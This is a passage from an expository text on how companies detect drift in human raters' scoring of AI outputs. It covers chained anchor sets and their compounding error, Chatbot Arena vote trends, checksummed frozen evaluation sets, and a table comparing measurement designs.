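An archive becomes less useful as raters start to recognise its outputs, facts in them become false, or standards rise so far that most of the outputs score near the bottom of the scale and can't fall much further. Outputs can also leak, for example if someone uses them in training materials for raters. The company then needs replacements, and it should have raters score both sets of anchors on the same date before it retires the old ones.

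Suppose scores for set A fall by 0.3 between January and June. Raters also score set B in June, and its scores fall by 0.3 by December. The total shift is −0.6, although nobody scored the same outputs in both January and December. If raters had first scored set B in July, the total would leave out any change between June and July.

Each replacement adds a link to the chain, and each link adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the total has a standard error of 0.2 after four links and 0.3 after nine. Errors in the same direction accumulate faster. A bias of 0.05 per link becomes 0.2 after four links and 0.45 after nine. Such a bias could arise if the company always chose its most highly rated recent outputs as replacements, since those outputs tend to get lower ratings when rated again.

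The Chatbot Arena results also depend on short, overlapping comparisons. Half of the votes on unchanged models were for pairs that were on the site for about two months or less. Among pairs judged over at least six months, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.10 points a month, compared with 1.71 across all pairs. Error in linking the short comparisons could explain part of the gap, as could the choice of models, since most of the long-lived pairs consisted of open models from 2023.

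The shift that Chen and colleagues measured with some models applied well to most others. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated each month's change in voters' standards from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting that change reduced the models' average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Four of the 18 still had a statistically significant trend, so one correction did not suit every model.

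A company can check its chain by keeping part of the original archive in reserve. Suppose raters score this part in January and not again until three years later. If its scores have fallen by 0.6 while the chain shows a fall of 1.0, and the facts in the outputs are still correct, the chain probably contains an error.

The company needs to be able to prove that its files have not changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a sample record for a frozen set used to monitor a language model's labels. The record includes a dated version name and a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered the contents. It also tracks the model's agreement with human labels, which falls from 0.61 in August to 0.58 in October and 0.53 in November. The November figure triggers a warning because it is 0.08 below the August figure. If each figure were compared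 only with the previous one, the November fall would be 0.05, and a slow decline could continue for a long time in steps too small to notice.

### Choosing a design

The designs differ in which ratings they require and in what a company must assume before it attributes a change to its raters.

| Design | Ratings available | Change attributed to raters | Key assumption | Check that could refute it |
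|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log with a second measure | New outputs, with comments or test results | Change in scores that the second measure does not predict | The second measure means the same on both dates | Have raters score some old outputs again and compare the shifts |
| Unchanged models in service | Votes on old models' answers to new prompts | Change in votes on the same pair of models | Prompts have not become harder for these models | Repeat the comparison with stored answers |
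| Frozen set scored by the current pool | The same outputs on two dates | Change in their average, from drift and turnover together | Outputs have not lost value, and the surrounding outputs have not affected scores | Check old facts, and repeat some sessions with the original mix |
| Old and new outputs on one date | Outputs of every vintage, in random order | Only drift while scoring is under way | Raters do not know which outputs are old | Ask raters to guess the dates |
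| Rater panel | The same people and outputs on two dates | Average change within people | People who left would have changed by the same amount, and memory has no effect | Pay a random sample of leavers to return, and add outputs that raters have not seen |
| Randomised exposure | Stored outputs, scored by groups that worked with different models | Difference between the groups | The groups' exposure outside the trial has not hidden the effect | Record outside use, and vary the amount of exposure |
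| Returning and new raters with an archive | Familiar, unfamiliar and new outputs | Repetition, tenure and date, as separate shifts | Recruits are alike on both dates | Delay some recruits' start at random and compare them with people hired later |
| Fitted stand-in | New outputs' scores and predictions from old ratings | Actual scores minus predictions | The fitted model extends to new kinds of output | Predict ratings of a model left out of the fitting |
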